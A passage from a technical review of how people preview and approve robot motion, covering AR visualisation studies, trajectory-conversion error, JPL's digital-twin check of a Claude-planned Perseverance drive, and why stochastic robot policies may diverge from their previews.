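Gruenefeld and colleagues compared three ways to show an industrial arm's planned motion: a line along the gripper's future path, a virtual copy of the arm, and a cylinder that marked out a volume of space. People anticipated the arm's next motion best with the cylinder. They also felt most confident and safest with it, and moved their heads least.

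That result may not carry over to approval. A cylinder is a simple way to show a worker which area to avoid, but it outlines the arm only crudely and includes space that will stay empty. An approver who wants to know whether the elbow will clear a glass by 20 mm needs to see the elbow. Rosen and colleagues' task was closer to this kind of check, but they did not include a volume, so the two studies do not show which drawing is better for catching a collision.

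In a study with 60 people, Walker and colleagues tested four augmented-reality designs for showing a drone's intended motion. According to Schreiter and colleagues, the designs significantly improved people's efficiency and their understanding of what the drone was going to do. People generally rated the more explicit designs as clearer and more usable, although the designs involved trade-offs. A drone's motion is easier to draw than a robot arm's because a drone moves as a single compact body, so a few markers along its route show nearly all of the space it will pass through.

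Schreiter and colleagues asked six people to stand 85 cm from a table while a robot arm moved a mock ultrasound probe towards it in straight lines. Through a HoloLens 2, participants saw different ways of marking the probe's stopping points, its path and its progress. They then rated each from 1 to 5.

Plain spheres were the easiest markers of the stopping points to understand (4.67), ahead of arrowheads (4.33) and virtual copies of the probe (3.83). But people felt least safe with the spheres (2.50, compared with 3.83 for arrowheads) and preferred the arrowheads overall because these showed which way the arm would go next. They complained that the copies of the probe blocked their view of the real scene.

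Among the path displays, a continuous ribbon scored lowest for helping people predict the next motion (2.50), and people said it also hid the scene. Rows of spheres, boxes or arrowheads scored between 3.00 and 3.33. Half of the group thought a progress display was unnecessary. The favourite progress display was a colour gradient along the path, which added no new element to the view, although people rated a percentage figure and a filling circle easier to understand.

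Six people are too few to rank the designs confidently, and the ratings measure opinions, not whether anyone predicted the motion correctly. The complaints about blocked views are still useful for preview design, because a more complete drawing of the robot covers more of the table, including the objects the approver has to compare it with.

### Attention and confidence

An approver may also need to notice things the preview leaves out, such as a colleague reaching across the table. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, tested whether a headset leaves people more aware of their surroundings than a phone does. Thirty people each walked through a cluttered room while a robot dog explored it ahead of them. The robot marked certain tables as stations, and the person did a word puzzle at each one in turn, as a stand-in for rescue work.

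Fifteen participants used a Magic Leap 2 headset that displayed the robot's planned motion. It drew red arrows on the floor along the robot's next 4.5 metres, a dashed line for the participant's own route, a red ball above the robot that was visible through obstacles, and a small map in the corner. The other fifteen saw the same information on a phone map. They also wore the headset, with its drawings switched off, so the experimenters could track their eyes and position.

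At three moments, the experimenters blanked the headset's display, paused the robot and asked six questions. Three were about the robot and three were about a hazard: a remote-controlled car crossing the room, a table at head height, or a person walking in while looking at a phone. Each set of three had one question about what was there, one about what it meant and one about what would happen next.

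The headset helped people locate the robot. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where it was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. This difference (p = 0.02) would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after correcting for the three questions that Qu and colleagues tested separately. Their overall statistical model also found an advantage for the headset on questions about the robot, but the advantage was smaller for questions about what the robot would do next. Those questions matter most to an approver, and the arrows on the floor were meant to help people answer them.

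The two groups did not differ significantly on the nine questions about hazards. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the eye tracking suggests why there might be none. Both groups spent about the same share of their viewing time on the real surroundings, 29.8% with the headset and 29.4% with the phone. Phone users spent 64.7% of their time looking at the phone, while headset users split a similar share between the small map (35.0%) and the lines and markers in the room (28.3%).

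Qu and colleagues recommend using such drawings sparingly, for instance by putting a sign at each turn instead of a continuous line on the floor. They also think people may need to look at the drawings less as they get used to them. None of the headset users had used a see-through headset more than once or twice before.

An approver standing in front of an arm has less to keep track of than someone walking through an obstacle course, so the display may distract them less. But ghost arms take up the part of the table where the glass and people's hands are.

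Headset users were more confident that they would notice unexpected changes, rating this 3.0 out of 5 compared with 2.47 for phone users. They were also less likely to say that the display drew their attention away from the room. But they did no better on the questions about the room. This would be a form of over-trust, but the evidence is weak because the difference in confidence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

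Rosen and colleagues' results contain a similar mismatch. Participants felt they could predict collisions better with the stop button than with the monitor, but they were right slightly less often with the stop button. Neither difference was significant. Participants felt most confident with the headset, and they were also more accurate with it. It is harder to say whether they were too confident for people who got one motion in four wrong, because a rating of 5.28 out of 7 does not translate into an expected number of errors.

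A phone app from Bowling Green State University and New York University drew strong approval from its users in a test with 58 people, according to NYU Tandon's news release *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*. The app overlays the phone's camera view of a wheeled robot's surroundings with a pin at the robot's destination, its planned route, or a virtual copy of the robot that drives ahead with a safety zone around it. Participants watched a series of scenarios and answered questions, including whether an object would get in the robot's way and which areas would stay safe to stand in.

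Participants scored 86.5% on average, and more than 96% said the app helped them understand the robot's intentions and made them more confident in predicting its behaviour. The news release also says people became significantly better at anticipating the robot. However, it describes no group that answered the same questions without the app, so the score does not show how much the app contributed. Many people might have spotted an obstacle in the robot's way just by looking at the room.

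Asking whether an object is in the way is close to asking whether a plan is faulty, but Rosen and colleagues' experiment is the more demanding test because half of its planned motions ended in a collision. Qu and colleagues had a researcher steer the robot along a fixed route, so their experiment did not test what people do when a robot departs from the displayed path. A fuller test would have the robot carry out the plans people approve but sometimes do something else, to measure how quickly people stop a motion they have already approved.

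### How far the drawing is from the arm

Some of Rosen and colleagues' participants noticed that the trail did not line up perfectly with Baxter. The experimenters attribute this to manual alignment and to errors in how the headset tracked its own position. Over long periods of use, they saw the drawing drift by several centimetres, far more than the 2 to 3 mm of the newer headsets mentioned earlier. In the cup example, a drift of 30 mm could use up the clearance and make the ghost arm pass on the wrong side of the glass's edge.

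Aligning the virtual robot by eye can leave it slightly turned. A turn of one degree moves the drawing by about 17 mm one metre from the robot's base, so the error grows towards the gripper, where precision usually matters most. Rosen and colleagues considered aligning the headset automatically with printed codes, but chose the manual method because the headset had trouble with complicated shapes and shiny surfaces.

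Hernández and colleagues ask the user to line up a virtual object with a real one once per session, while fixed cameras track the real one. In Qu and colleagues' system, the headset and robot first detect the same printed marker, and then software keeps correcting the alignment by matching the headset's 3D map of the room to the robot's laser scans. Unlike a single alignment at the start, this can reduce drift during a session.

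In *ROS2MR*, Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured an error that arises before the headset draws anything. Many robots run on ROS 2, a set of open-source tools that lets a robot's programs exchange data. A ROS 2 trajectory lists joint angles and times, and sometimes the speed of each joint at those times. A headset app needs a position for every frame, about 30 times a second, so a converter has to fill in the motion between the listed points.

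If the list includes speeds, ROS2MR joins neighbouring points with a cubic curve that matches the angle and speed at both ends. Otherwise, it uses a straight line. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues tested both methods on an eight-second motion of six joints, for which they had an exact formula. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, and the largest single error.

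| Points in the list | With speeds: average error | Without speeds: average error | Without speeds: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401, evenly spaced | 0.00003° | 0.00009° | 0.0003° |
| 7, unevenly spaced | 0.00003° | 0.43° | 1.41° |
| 5, evenly spaced | 0.00003° | 0.85° | 2.42° |

The formula for the sixth joint shows where the largest error comes from. Its angle in radians after $t$ seconds is

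$$q_6(t) = 1.2\left[3\left(\tfrac{t}{8}\right)^2 - 2\left(\tfrac{t}{8}\right)^3\right]$$

In the shortest list, the joint starts from rest at the first point and has turned 10.7 degrees by the second point, two seconds later. A straight line between these points puts the joint at 5.4 degrees after one second. But the joint is still speeding up then and has turned only 3.0 degrees, so the display is wrong by 2.4 degrees.

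To an approver, this error would look like bad timing. All six joints in the test move in fixed proportions to one another, so the ghost arm passes through exactly the same positions as the planned one, but at different times. After one second, it is about 0.4 seconds ahead. A still trail like Rosen and colleagues' would look correct, while an animation would run early in some parts and late in others. In most plans, the joints do not move in fixed proportions, so joining the points with straight lines would also change the route.

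The resulting error at the gripper depends on the arm. For a UR5e, a common industrial arm with a reach of 850 mm, an error of 0.85 degrees at the shoulder moves the gripper by about 13 mm when the arm is fully outstretched, and an error of 2.42 degrees moves it by about 36 mm. When the list includes speeds, the same calculation gives an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

That last figure is flattering because the test motion is itself a cubic curve, which the method can reproduce exactly, leaving only rounding error. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues caution against expecting the same accuracy for other motions. The practical lesson is to include the speeds or use closely spaced points. In a second test motion, leaving out the speeds produced joint-speed errors of up to 1.07 degrees per second even with 401 points, although the positions were almost perfect.

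The converter can also shift when the gripper opens or closes. A command at 0.51 seconds first appeared in the frame at 0.533 seconds, and a very brief opening between two frames could disappear. An approver would hardly notice the 23-millisecond delay, but a missing release would change what the preview shows the robot doing with the cup.

Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues measured only the converted files, not how the headset plays them or how they compare with a moving robot. The headset and the robot can move slightly differently between the points of the same stored trajectory, because the robot's own controller also has to fill in the motion there. The standard ROS 2 controller, for example, can use a more complex curve when the trajectory includes accelerations, which the converter ignores when it fills in the motion.

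## Rehearsal in a digital twin: an AI-planned Mars drive and factory robots

Engineers can avoid the mismatch between a display's software and the robot's controller by simulating the robot with a copy of its real control software. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) checks drives for its Perseverance Mars rover this way, and many factories do the same for robot arms.

In December 2025, JPL used a digital twin to rehearse a Mars route that an AI model had planned. The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). One of Anthropic's Claude models proposed the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

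The rover's human drivers on Earth are the approvers in this case, and they have to find mistakes before they send the plan because they couldn't stop the rover quickly. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal takes about 20 minutes to cross. A driver watching a live picture would see a problem 20 minutes late, and a command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. The second drive lasted two and a half hours at an average of about 98 metres an hour, so the rover would cover about 66 metres in those 40 minutes.

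### From orbital images to rover commands

Claude worked from images of the area taken by HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and from elevation data showing the slope of the ground. JPL's engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and revised the waypoints over several passes. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

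JPL ran these commands through its digital twin and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft sends about itself. Engineers reviewed the plan, made some changes and sent it to Mars.

A model like Claude can give different answers to the same request, but as with MoveIt's random plans, this variation made no difference after approval because the engineers approved a fixed set of commands. Claude took no part in the drive itself.

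Conventional software on board the rover drove the wheels. Its self-driving part, AutoNav, scans the terrain ahead and steers around obstacles between waypoints. Human drivers also planned the opening stretch of the 10 December drive, using images from the rover. Some press coverage blurred this division of labour. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by the AI model, although the same article mentions that the rover can deviate from its commands.

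### What the twin can check

JPL's account of the drives does not name the digital twin. It was probably SSim (Surface Simulation) or a successor, since Anthropic describes a simulation that the mission uses every day. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) explains how SSim works.

SSim runs the rover's flight software on an ordinary computer. It takes in the planned commands, the starting position of the rover's moving parts, elevation maps of the terrain, and several hundred thousand variables copied from the real rover's memory. With those variables, the simulated software starts in the same state as the software on Mars. SSim produces a log of the messages the rover would send and a history of its positions. The same inputs always give the same result.

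A simulation takes about 20 seconds, so drivers can move a waypoint and rerun the simulation to see the result. The team runs about 60 simulations on a planning day. A program called MobSketch draws the simulated wheel tracks on a 3D model of the ground, along with the areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid. This is a preview like a ghost arm in a headset, except that the rover's own software has computed the motion.

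Such a simulation can catch a command that the flight software would reject, or a valid command that does something its author didn't intend. It can also show the rover tilting too far on a slope that appears in the elevation map. These checks are useful for commands from a language model, which can look correct but contain a mistake.

The drivers also use simulation results to set limits for the real drive, such as the greatest tilt and the range of headings they expect. The rover checks dozens of conditions eight times a second as it moves, and stops if it exceeds a limit. At 98 metres an hour, it travels about 3.4 mm between checks.

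JPL says it used the twin to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The 500,000 variables indicate how much of the rover's behaviour JPL checked, but not how accurately the simulation represented the ground.

The twin in the account of the December drives is virtual, but JPL also has a physical test rover on Earth called OPTIMISM. It helps engineers find out whether Perseverance can safely carry out commands, according to JPL's *Twin of NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Begins Terrain Tests*.

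### What the twin cannot know about the ground

The drivers' best-documented change to Claude's plan was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Rover images that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

JPL says the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", but those ground-level images were an important exception. Anthropic describes the engineers' changes as minor, but it is describing its own product's work, and JPL's account does not list the edits.

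The twin might not have revealed the problem. If the elevation map leaves out a ripple, the simulated rover drives over smooth ground and every variable looks normal. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an orbital map JPL sent to the rover that same month had pixels 50 cm wide. A rock 25 cm wide would cover only a quarter of one pixel.

A better map would still not show how loose the sand is. In 2022, Perseverance stopped 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive because its wheels were slipping by 65.5%, above the drivers' limit of 60%. At that rate, the rover advances about 35 cm for every metre its wheels turn. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. The drivers raised the limit and tried again three Martian days later, but the rover stopped again. It got across on the third attempt, a week after the first.

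Human planners make the same kind of mistake when they judge ground by its appearance. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, many drives up a slope called Summerland Trail stopped early because the soil was so loose. The team had expected the slope to be simple, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The drivers eventually got the rover up by heading for a rockier side of the hill and driving backwards and across the slope.

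Ageing hardware can also make the rover differ from its twin. Maimone and colleagues describe a secondary computer on the rover that gave slightly different positions when it processed the same data several times. They traced this to at least 46 faulty memory cells, which could flip from 1 to 0 within seconds. The differences were under a millimetre, but a clean copy of the software on Earth would not have produced them. JPL now has the rover run the calculation at least twice and accept the answer only if two results agree to within about 10 cm.

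Verma and colleagues report that 15 of 169 drives planned by human drivers up to October 2022, about 9%, ended with an unexpected fault. The faults included software bugs as well as slipping. At that rate, two drives in a row would avoid an unexpected fault about 83% of the time, so the two successful drives in December cannot show whether Claude's routes are safer or riskier than human ones.

### The planned route and the actual one

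NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* captions JPL's map of the 10 December drive, which is drawn over an orbital image. Magenta lines show where the wheels would have gone if the rover had followed the AI-planned waypoints exactly. Orange lines show where it went, based on data it sent back afterwards. Short blue lines mark the stretch the human drivers planned. Pale green boxes mark "keep-in zones", the only areas where AutoNav may choose a route.

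NASA describes the orange track as "very closely matching" the magenta one, but neither NASA nor JPL gives the difference in metres. The image covers a 246-metre drive, so a half-metre detour around a rock could be almost invisible. The orange track also depends on how accurately the rover, or the engineers who processed its data, determined the rover's position, so some of the difference between the tracks may be measurement error.

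AutoNav can depart from the plan because it has better information about the next few metres than anyone on Earth had when they approved the route. As the rover moves, AutoNav builds a height map from the camera images and compares possible paths. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows this process in an animation, where black lines spreading out ahead of the rover mark the possible paths. The drivers use the animation to understand why the software chose one path over another. They see these paths only after the drive, since the height map does not exist until the rover gets there.

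Perseverance can also drive with less freedom to change its route. Maimone and colleagues give the distance it had covered in each mode by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | How it treats the planned path | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and forbidden areas | 31,857 m | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the path, but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path without reacting to obstacles | 9,911 m | 23% |

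Guarded driving would suit an approver who wants the robot to follow the path on the screen or not move at all. The drivers hardly ever choose it, probably in part because a rover that stops at a rock has to wait for new instructions from Earth, whereas AutoNav can go around the rock. A robot arm on a table would lose much less time by stopping, because it could ask a person beside it.

With keep-in zones, the drivers approve an area instead of an exact line, and the software may choose any safe route inside it. In the cup example, an engineer could define a region to the right of the glass and have the arm stop if its planned motion would leave that region. The approver would not know the exact route, but would know that the arm should not swing towards the left side of the table. This works only if the software enforces the boundary as well as drawing it.

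### Factory programs on a copy of the controller

Many factory robots repeat a fixed program, such as moving to a part, gripping it and placing it in a machine. The program lists positions and speeds, and the robot's controller works out how each joint should move from one position to the next. Manufacturers use their own methods for this, so a general-purpose simulator can get the route wrong even if it has the right program.

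For example, suppose a program tells the gripper to move along one straight line and then turn a right angle onto another. To avoid stopping at the corner, the controller may round it off. If the curve is part of a circle that starts at a distance $d$ before the corner, the gripper misses the corner by

$$d(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 0.41\,d$$

With $d$ = 50 mm, the gripper passes about 21 mm inside the corner. A preview that drew a sharp corner would be wrong by that much, more than the whole clearance around the glass in the cup example.

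A simulator that uses the controller's own software rounds corners the same way the real controller does. ROBOGUIDE, from the Japanese robot maker FANUC, and RobotStudio, from the Swiss-Swedish company ABB, both let engineers test programs this way. In 2026, FANUC and the chip company Nvidia promoted a closer link between ROBOGUIDE and Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim. According to the news site Infobae, the two companies say their digital twins reproduce the real machines' trajectories and cycle times exactly because they use the same control algorithms. FANUC also says the link eliminates inconsistencies between simulated and real movements.

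These claims come from companies that sell the products. Infobae reports no independent test and no figure for any remaining error. A convincing test would involve running the same programs in the simulator and on a real robot, tracking the gripper with an external instrument, and publishing the differences at several speeds and loads.

The claim is plausible if "identical" refers to the motion that the controller commands. The real arm may bend under a heavy part, and its joints may lag slightly at high speed. The virtual factory may also be inaccurate. If the real table stands 5 mm from its modeled position, the arm can follow the simulated trajectory perfectly and still miss the part by 5 mm.

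Like JPL, FANUC and Nvidia simulate the robot with its real control software. But factory engineers have more control over the robot's surroundings. They can bolt down the table, hold each part in a fixture and measure where everything is, while JPL can't change the Martian terrain.

The combined software can be used for less orderly factory tasks, such as picking parts from a random pile in a bin. If the robot cannot extract one part, it can try another. A simulation can show how the robot handles a particular virtual pile, but the real parts will lie differently, so the robot may reach for a different part first.

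### When a learned policy replaces the program

FANUC has also presented a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. Infobae reports that it uses Nvidia's GR00T N model and learned from human demonstrations. FANUC says that it moves more smoothly than other robots trained by imitation, which does not mean that its motion matches a simulation.

A copy of the controller can still predict how the arms will carry out each action chunk. But the real shirt will not wrinkle exactly like the virtual one, so the policy receives different images and may output a different action, which moves the cloth differently again. Small errors do not build up this way with a fixed program, because the controller keeps returning the joints to the same stored positions. If the policy is stochastic, its random draws can also differ.

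A simple formula shows how much this feedback can matter. Let $d_n$ be the distance between the simulated and real gripper after $n$ chunks, with no difference at the start:

$$d_{n+1} = a\,d_n + e$$

Here $e$ is the new error in each chunk, and $a$ is the factor by which the policy's reaction multiplies the existing difference. Suppose $e$ is 0.5 mm and the arm fetches the cup in ten chunks. If the policy halves the difference in each chunk ($a$ = 0.5), the final difference is 1 mm. If it enlarges the difference by 30% ($a$ = 1.3), the final difference is 21 mm.

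Both cases are possible. A policy that can see the cup may correct small errors and bring the real gripper to the same place as the simulated one, even by a different route. But near a point where the gripper could pass the glass on either side, a small difference in the image may send the real one around the opposite side from the simulated one. Real policies do not have a constant $a$, so engineers would have to measure the gap by comparing simulated and real rollouts.

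Daniel Scuzzarello, a Siemens executive for South America, told Exame (2026) that there is no reliable way to guarantee that a simulation will anticipate every situation on a real factory floor. Siemens sells digital twins, so it has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

According to Scuzzarello, engineers can vary the lighting, the positions of objects and people's movements across thousands or millions of simulated runs. The results are evidence for approving a policy in general, not a preview of the robot's next motion. He says engineers should then test the robot physically under controlled conditions and use any failures to improve the twin. For real operation, Siemens also recommends speed limits, collision prevention, emergency stops and human supervision, which can reduce harm even when the robot does something that no simulation predicted.

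## Why a diffusion policy may not repeat the motion it previewed

A learned policy can move differently from its preview even when the real scene matches the virtual one perfectly, because it may draw different noise for the real run. In the diffusion policy that Chi and colleagues introduced, noise determines the route, and current robot models still generate actions in much the same way.

### From random noise to an action chunk

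In the Push-T test, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until it covers a target outline. Each action is a position for the gripper to move to, given by two numbers, so a chunk of 16 actions is a list of 32 numbers.

To produce a chunk, the software fills the list with random numbers from a bell curve. Drawn as a path, this would be a scribble. A neural network takes the scribble and the latest observations as input and estimates how much of each number is noise. The software subtracts part of that estimate, passes the result through the network again, and continues until a smooth path remains. Each step follows the equation

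$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $O_t$ denotes the observations at time $t$, and $A_t^{k}$ is the chunk with $k$ steps left. The network's estimate of the noise is $\varepsilon_\theta$, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the correction. The last term adds a little new noise at each step, so both the starting point and each later step are random.

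Engineers train the network by adding a known amount of noise to chunks of motion recorded from human demonstrations, then adjusting the network until it can predict the noise. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 denoising steps on the real robot, which together took 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

### Why both routes survive training

People demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrations of fetching the cup pass 10 cm to the left of the glass and half pass 10 cm to the right. A network trained to output one answer with the smallest average squared error would learn the average of the two paths, which goes straight through the glass.

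A diffusion policy avoids this because its correction depends on where the noisy path already is. Take only the sideways position of the gripper as it passes the glass, which is −10 cm or +10 cm in the demonstrations. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to get a noisy position $x$. The best possible estimate of the original position is then

$$\hat a = 10\tanh\left(\frac{10\,x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

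Early in the process, when the noise is large ($\sigma$ = 10 cm), the estimate for $x$ = 3 cm is 2.9 cm, still near the middle. Later, with $\sigma$ = 3 cm and the same $x$, it is almost exactly 10 cm. The corrections are weak at first and later push the path firmly to whichever side it has drifted towards, so a path at −3 cm would end up on the left. A perfectly trained network would go left and right as often as the demonstrators did.

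Chi and colleagues found this behaviour in Push-T, where their policy approached the block about equally often from either side. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either.

### A new draw at every re-query

Producing a whole chunk at once also keeps neighbouring actions on the same route. If the software sampled each action separately, one could belong to the left route and the next to the right, and the gripper would jitter between them.

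Executing too much of a chunk slows the robot's reactions, and Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions before querying the policy again worked best on most of their tasks. Their real Push-T robot received ten commands a second, and at that rate eight actions take 0.8 seconds.

The policy generates each chunk of actions from new noise, and the equation above does not include the unused actions from the previous chunk. The Push-T policy still kept to one side within each run, probably because the gripper had already moved to that side when the next image was taken. The noise has the most influence on the route while the gripper is still in front of the obstacle and can go either way.

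Many newer models, including π0, use flow matching instead of diffusion. The software still starts from random noise, but at each of a few steps, the network outputs a direction and speed for every number in the list, and the software moves the numbers accordingly. The prizewinning robot folding system in *Learning to Fold* (2026) takes ten such steps to produce a chunk of 30 actions.

Flow matching adds no further noise after the start. As Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, point out, the action is then a fixed function of the starting noise and the observation:

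$$a = \pi_\theta(z, o)$$

The same noise $z$ and the same observation $o$ give the same chunk, but in normal use the software draws a new $z$ at every re-query. *SEAM* (2026) describes how two successive chunks can then belong to incompatible modes, such as grasping from above and grasping from the side, although the camera image has hardly changed.

### The odds that a preview holds

Suppose that the arm goes right of the glass in 70% of draws and left in 30%. The software draws one chunk for the preview and, after approval, draws another for the run. The two match if both go right or both go left:

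$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

So the preview shows the wrong side 42% of the time. Approval determines whether the robot moves but doesn't affect its route. An approver who sits on the left may accept only previews that go right, but the new draw still goes left 30% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the two draws are independent and that the odds stay the same between them. The odds can change if someone moves the glass while the approver is thinking. The draws are not independent if the software reuses the noise.

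Now suppose that the robot does execute the chunk it showed, then re-queries 20 times, with a 2% chance of changing mode each time. The chance that it never leaves the original mode is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

With a re-query every 0.8 seconds, this run would last about 17 seconds. One run in three would include a change of route, even though each re-query keeps the same route 98% of the time.

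A constant 2% risk is unrealistic. Once the gripper is past the glass, it can't switch sides, so the risk falls to zero. Before that, it may be much higher. If only three re-queries happen while both routes are open, a 12.5% risk at each would give the same 67%. The re-queries may also not be independent. If the policy switches sides once because the gripper is right in front of the glass, it is probably more likely to switch again at the next image.

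Rare modes raise a different problem, because a preview may never show them. If 5% of draws swing the arm towards the approver, $n$ independent previews all miss this mode with probability $0.95^n$:

| Previews | Chance of never seeing the 5% mode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

An approver therefore needs 59 previews for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous swing at least once. Every preview starts from the current image, so no number of them will reveal a swing that becomes possible only after the arm has moved and the cameras have taken a new image.

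### How much real policies vary

The 70% and 30% are invented, and measured splits are often more uneven. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, trained a diffusion policy on simulated demonstrations of a robot opening one of three drawers. Each drawer appeared in a third of the data, and the policy received no instruction about which one to open. In 100 runs, the robot opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle one 15 times and the top one never.

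With those shares, two independent runs would open the same drawer about 75% of the time. No run opened the top drawer, but that doesn't rule out a rare third mode. If each run had a 3% chance of opening it, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 runs missed it.

The policy succeeded in every run because opening any drawer counted as success. But an approver who had seen the bottom drawer open in the preview would have seen a different one open in 15 runs out of 100. A test that recorded only success would have missed this inconsistency.

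Pan and colleagues found even less variety. They placed a flow-matching policy at the point in Push-T where the left and right routes are equally good, drew many chunks, and saw all of them go to the same side. Replacing the random starting noise with zeros did not change the scores on Push-T (0.97) or a kitchen task (0.99), and lowered the score on a tool-hanging task from 0.80 to 0.78. Averaging 64 chunks lowered the scores only slightly. If the chunks had been split between two sides of an obstacle, their average should have run into it.

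This differs from the even split that Chi and colleagues reported in the same test. The two teams used different policies and may have chosen different starting positions, so both results could be right. Pan and colleagues attribute their result to a shortage of data, since a few hundred demonstrations rarely include two people doing different things in nearly the same situation. The policy therefore learns one action for each situation and may learn a very different action for a slightly different one.

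That would reduce the risk from redrawing the noise, but the robot's motion could still differ from the preview. In the kitchen task, the robot does several jobs in any order. Over 1,000 runs, deterministic policies varied the order about as much as random ones did. Small differences in what the policy observed were enough to change which order it chose.

Pan and colleagues mostly studied policies trained for one task. They leave open how many modes appear in policies trained on many tasks, which are the most likely to receive a vague instruction.

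Repeated tests of larger models usually measure success, not routes:

- *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 repeatedly on identical simulated scenes. Random noise in the policy alone moved the average success rate by 2 to 3%.
- *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) repeated its tests of π0.5 and SmolVLA with new random draws. The two outcome rates it tracked moved by at most 2.25 and 2.75 percentage points. A 7-point difference between them shrank to 3 points in one case, so small differences between such rates are unreliable.
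- *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested four policies on a real low-cost arm. The same trained policy scored differently from one test to the next, and Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable of the four, although it had only two training runs at each data size.

A shift of 2 or 3% in an average is little help in predicting the next run. A policy can succeed 90% of the time in two tests and fail on different cups in each.

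### Whether inconsistency predicts failure

Successive chunks overlap, so engineers can measure wavering while the robot moves. The headset-controlled arm described earlier outputs 25 actions and executes 10, so the last 15 actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first 15 of the next. If the two sets differ, the planned motion has changed.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a failure alarm based on this idea, called STAC. At each re-query, STAC draws a batch of chunks and compares it with the previous batch over the time steps both cover. It compares batches because two single chunks may differ by chance, whereas two batches that both split evenly between left and right look the same. STAC adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of known successful runs stay below.

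In Push-T with blocks of unfamiliar sizes, STAC's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly, was above 90%. Measuring only the spread of chunks within one batch did worse, because successful runs also varied widely. In a preview, a wide spread of possible motions doesn't mean that the robot is about to fail, and a narrow spread doesn't mean that it will succeed.

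On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Those figures come from only 20 runs, half of them failures. If only 5% of runs failed, the same rates would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 runs.

STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy went wrong consistently, for example by confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which interprets video and text, to judge whether the robot was making progress. Together, they caught 93% of these failures. An approver who watched a preview of such a motion might also catch the mistake, since the robot would do what the preview showed.

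He and colleagues tried using an adapted version of STAC's measure to decide when a robot should request help, but it worked poorly. It gave high scores when the gripper reversed direction, as it does between reaching for an object and lifting it, even though the robot could do this without help. Because the measure relied on comparisons with past actions, the warning could come after the robot had knocked over a cup. The spread of the policy's output was highest while the arm approached the first cup and low during the difficult step of fitting one cup into another.

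The paper's own method uses the network that removes the noise. The software picks many possible gripper positions near the current one and uses the network to compute a correction at each. These corrections form a field of arrows pointing towards the policy's target positions. If the arrows fall into groups that point in different directions, the policy has more than one way to proceed. The software scores the disagreement between groups, adds a small amount for the spread within each group, and requests help if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data.

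In the drawer task, the robot asked for help when it had to choose a drawer. A person steered it towards the right one, and it finished on its own. People controlled 8 of about 115 steps on average, compared with 16 to 22 for three other methods. In four tasks on a real robot, they controlled about 8% of the steps, and the robot succeeded every time. Asking at the fork could be more useful than previewing the whole motion, because the person chooses the mode instead of relying on the run to match the preview. However, the method can only find forks that show up in the network's corrections.

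Newer detectors use the chunks that the policy produces anyway, without drawing extra ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure the disagreement between successive chunks as

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D_a}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the length of a chunk, $s$ is the number of actions executed before re-querying, $D_a$ is the number of values in one action, and $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action predicted at moment $t$ for moment $t+i$. ActProbe combines this number with the overall size of the commands, the time elapsed and a description of the task.

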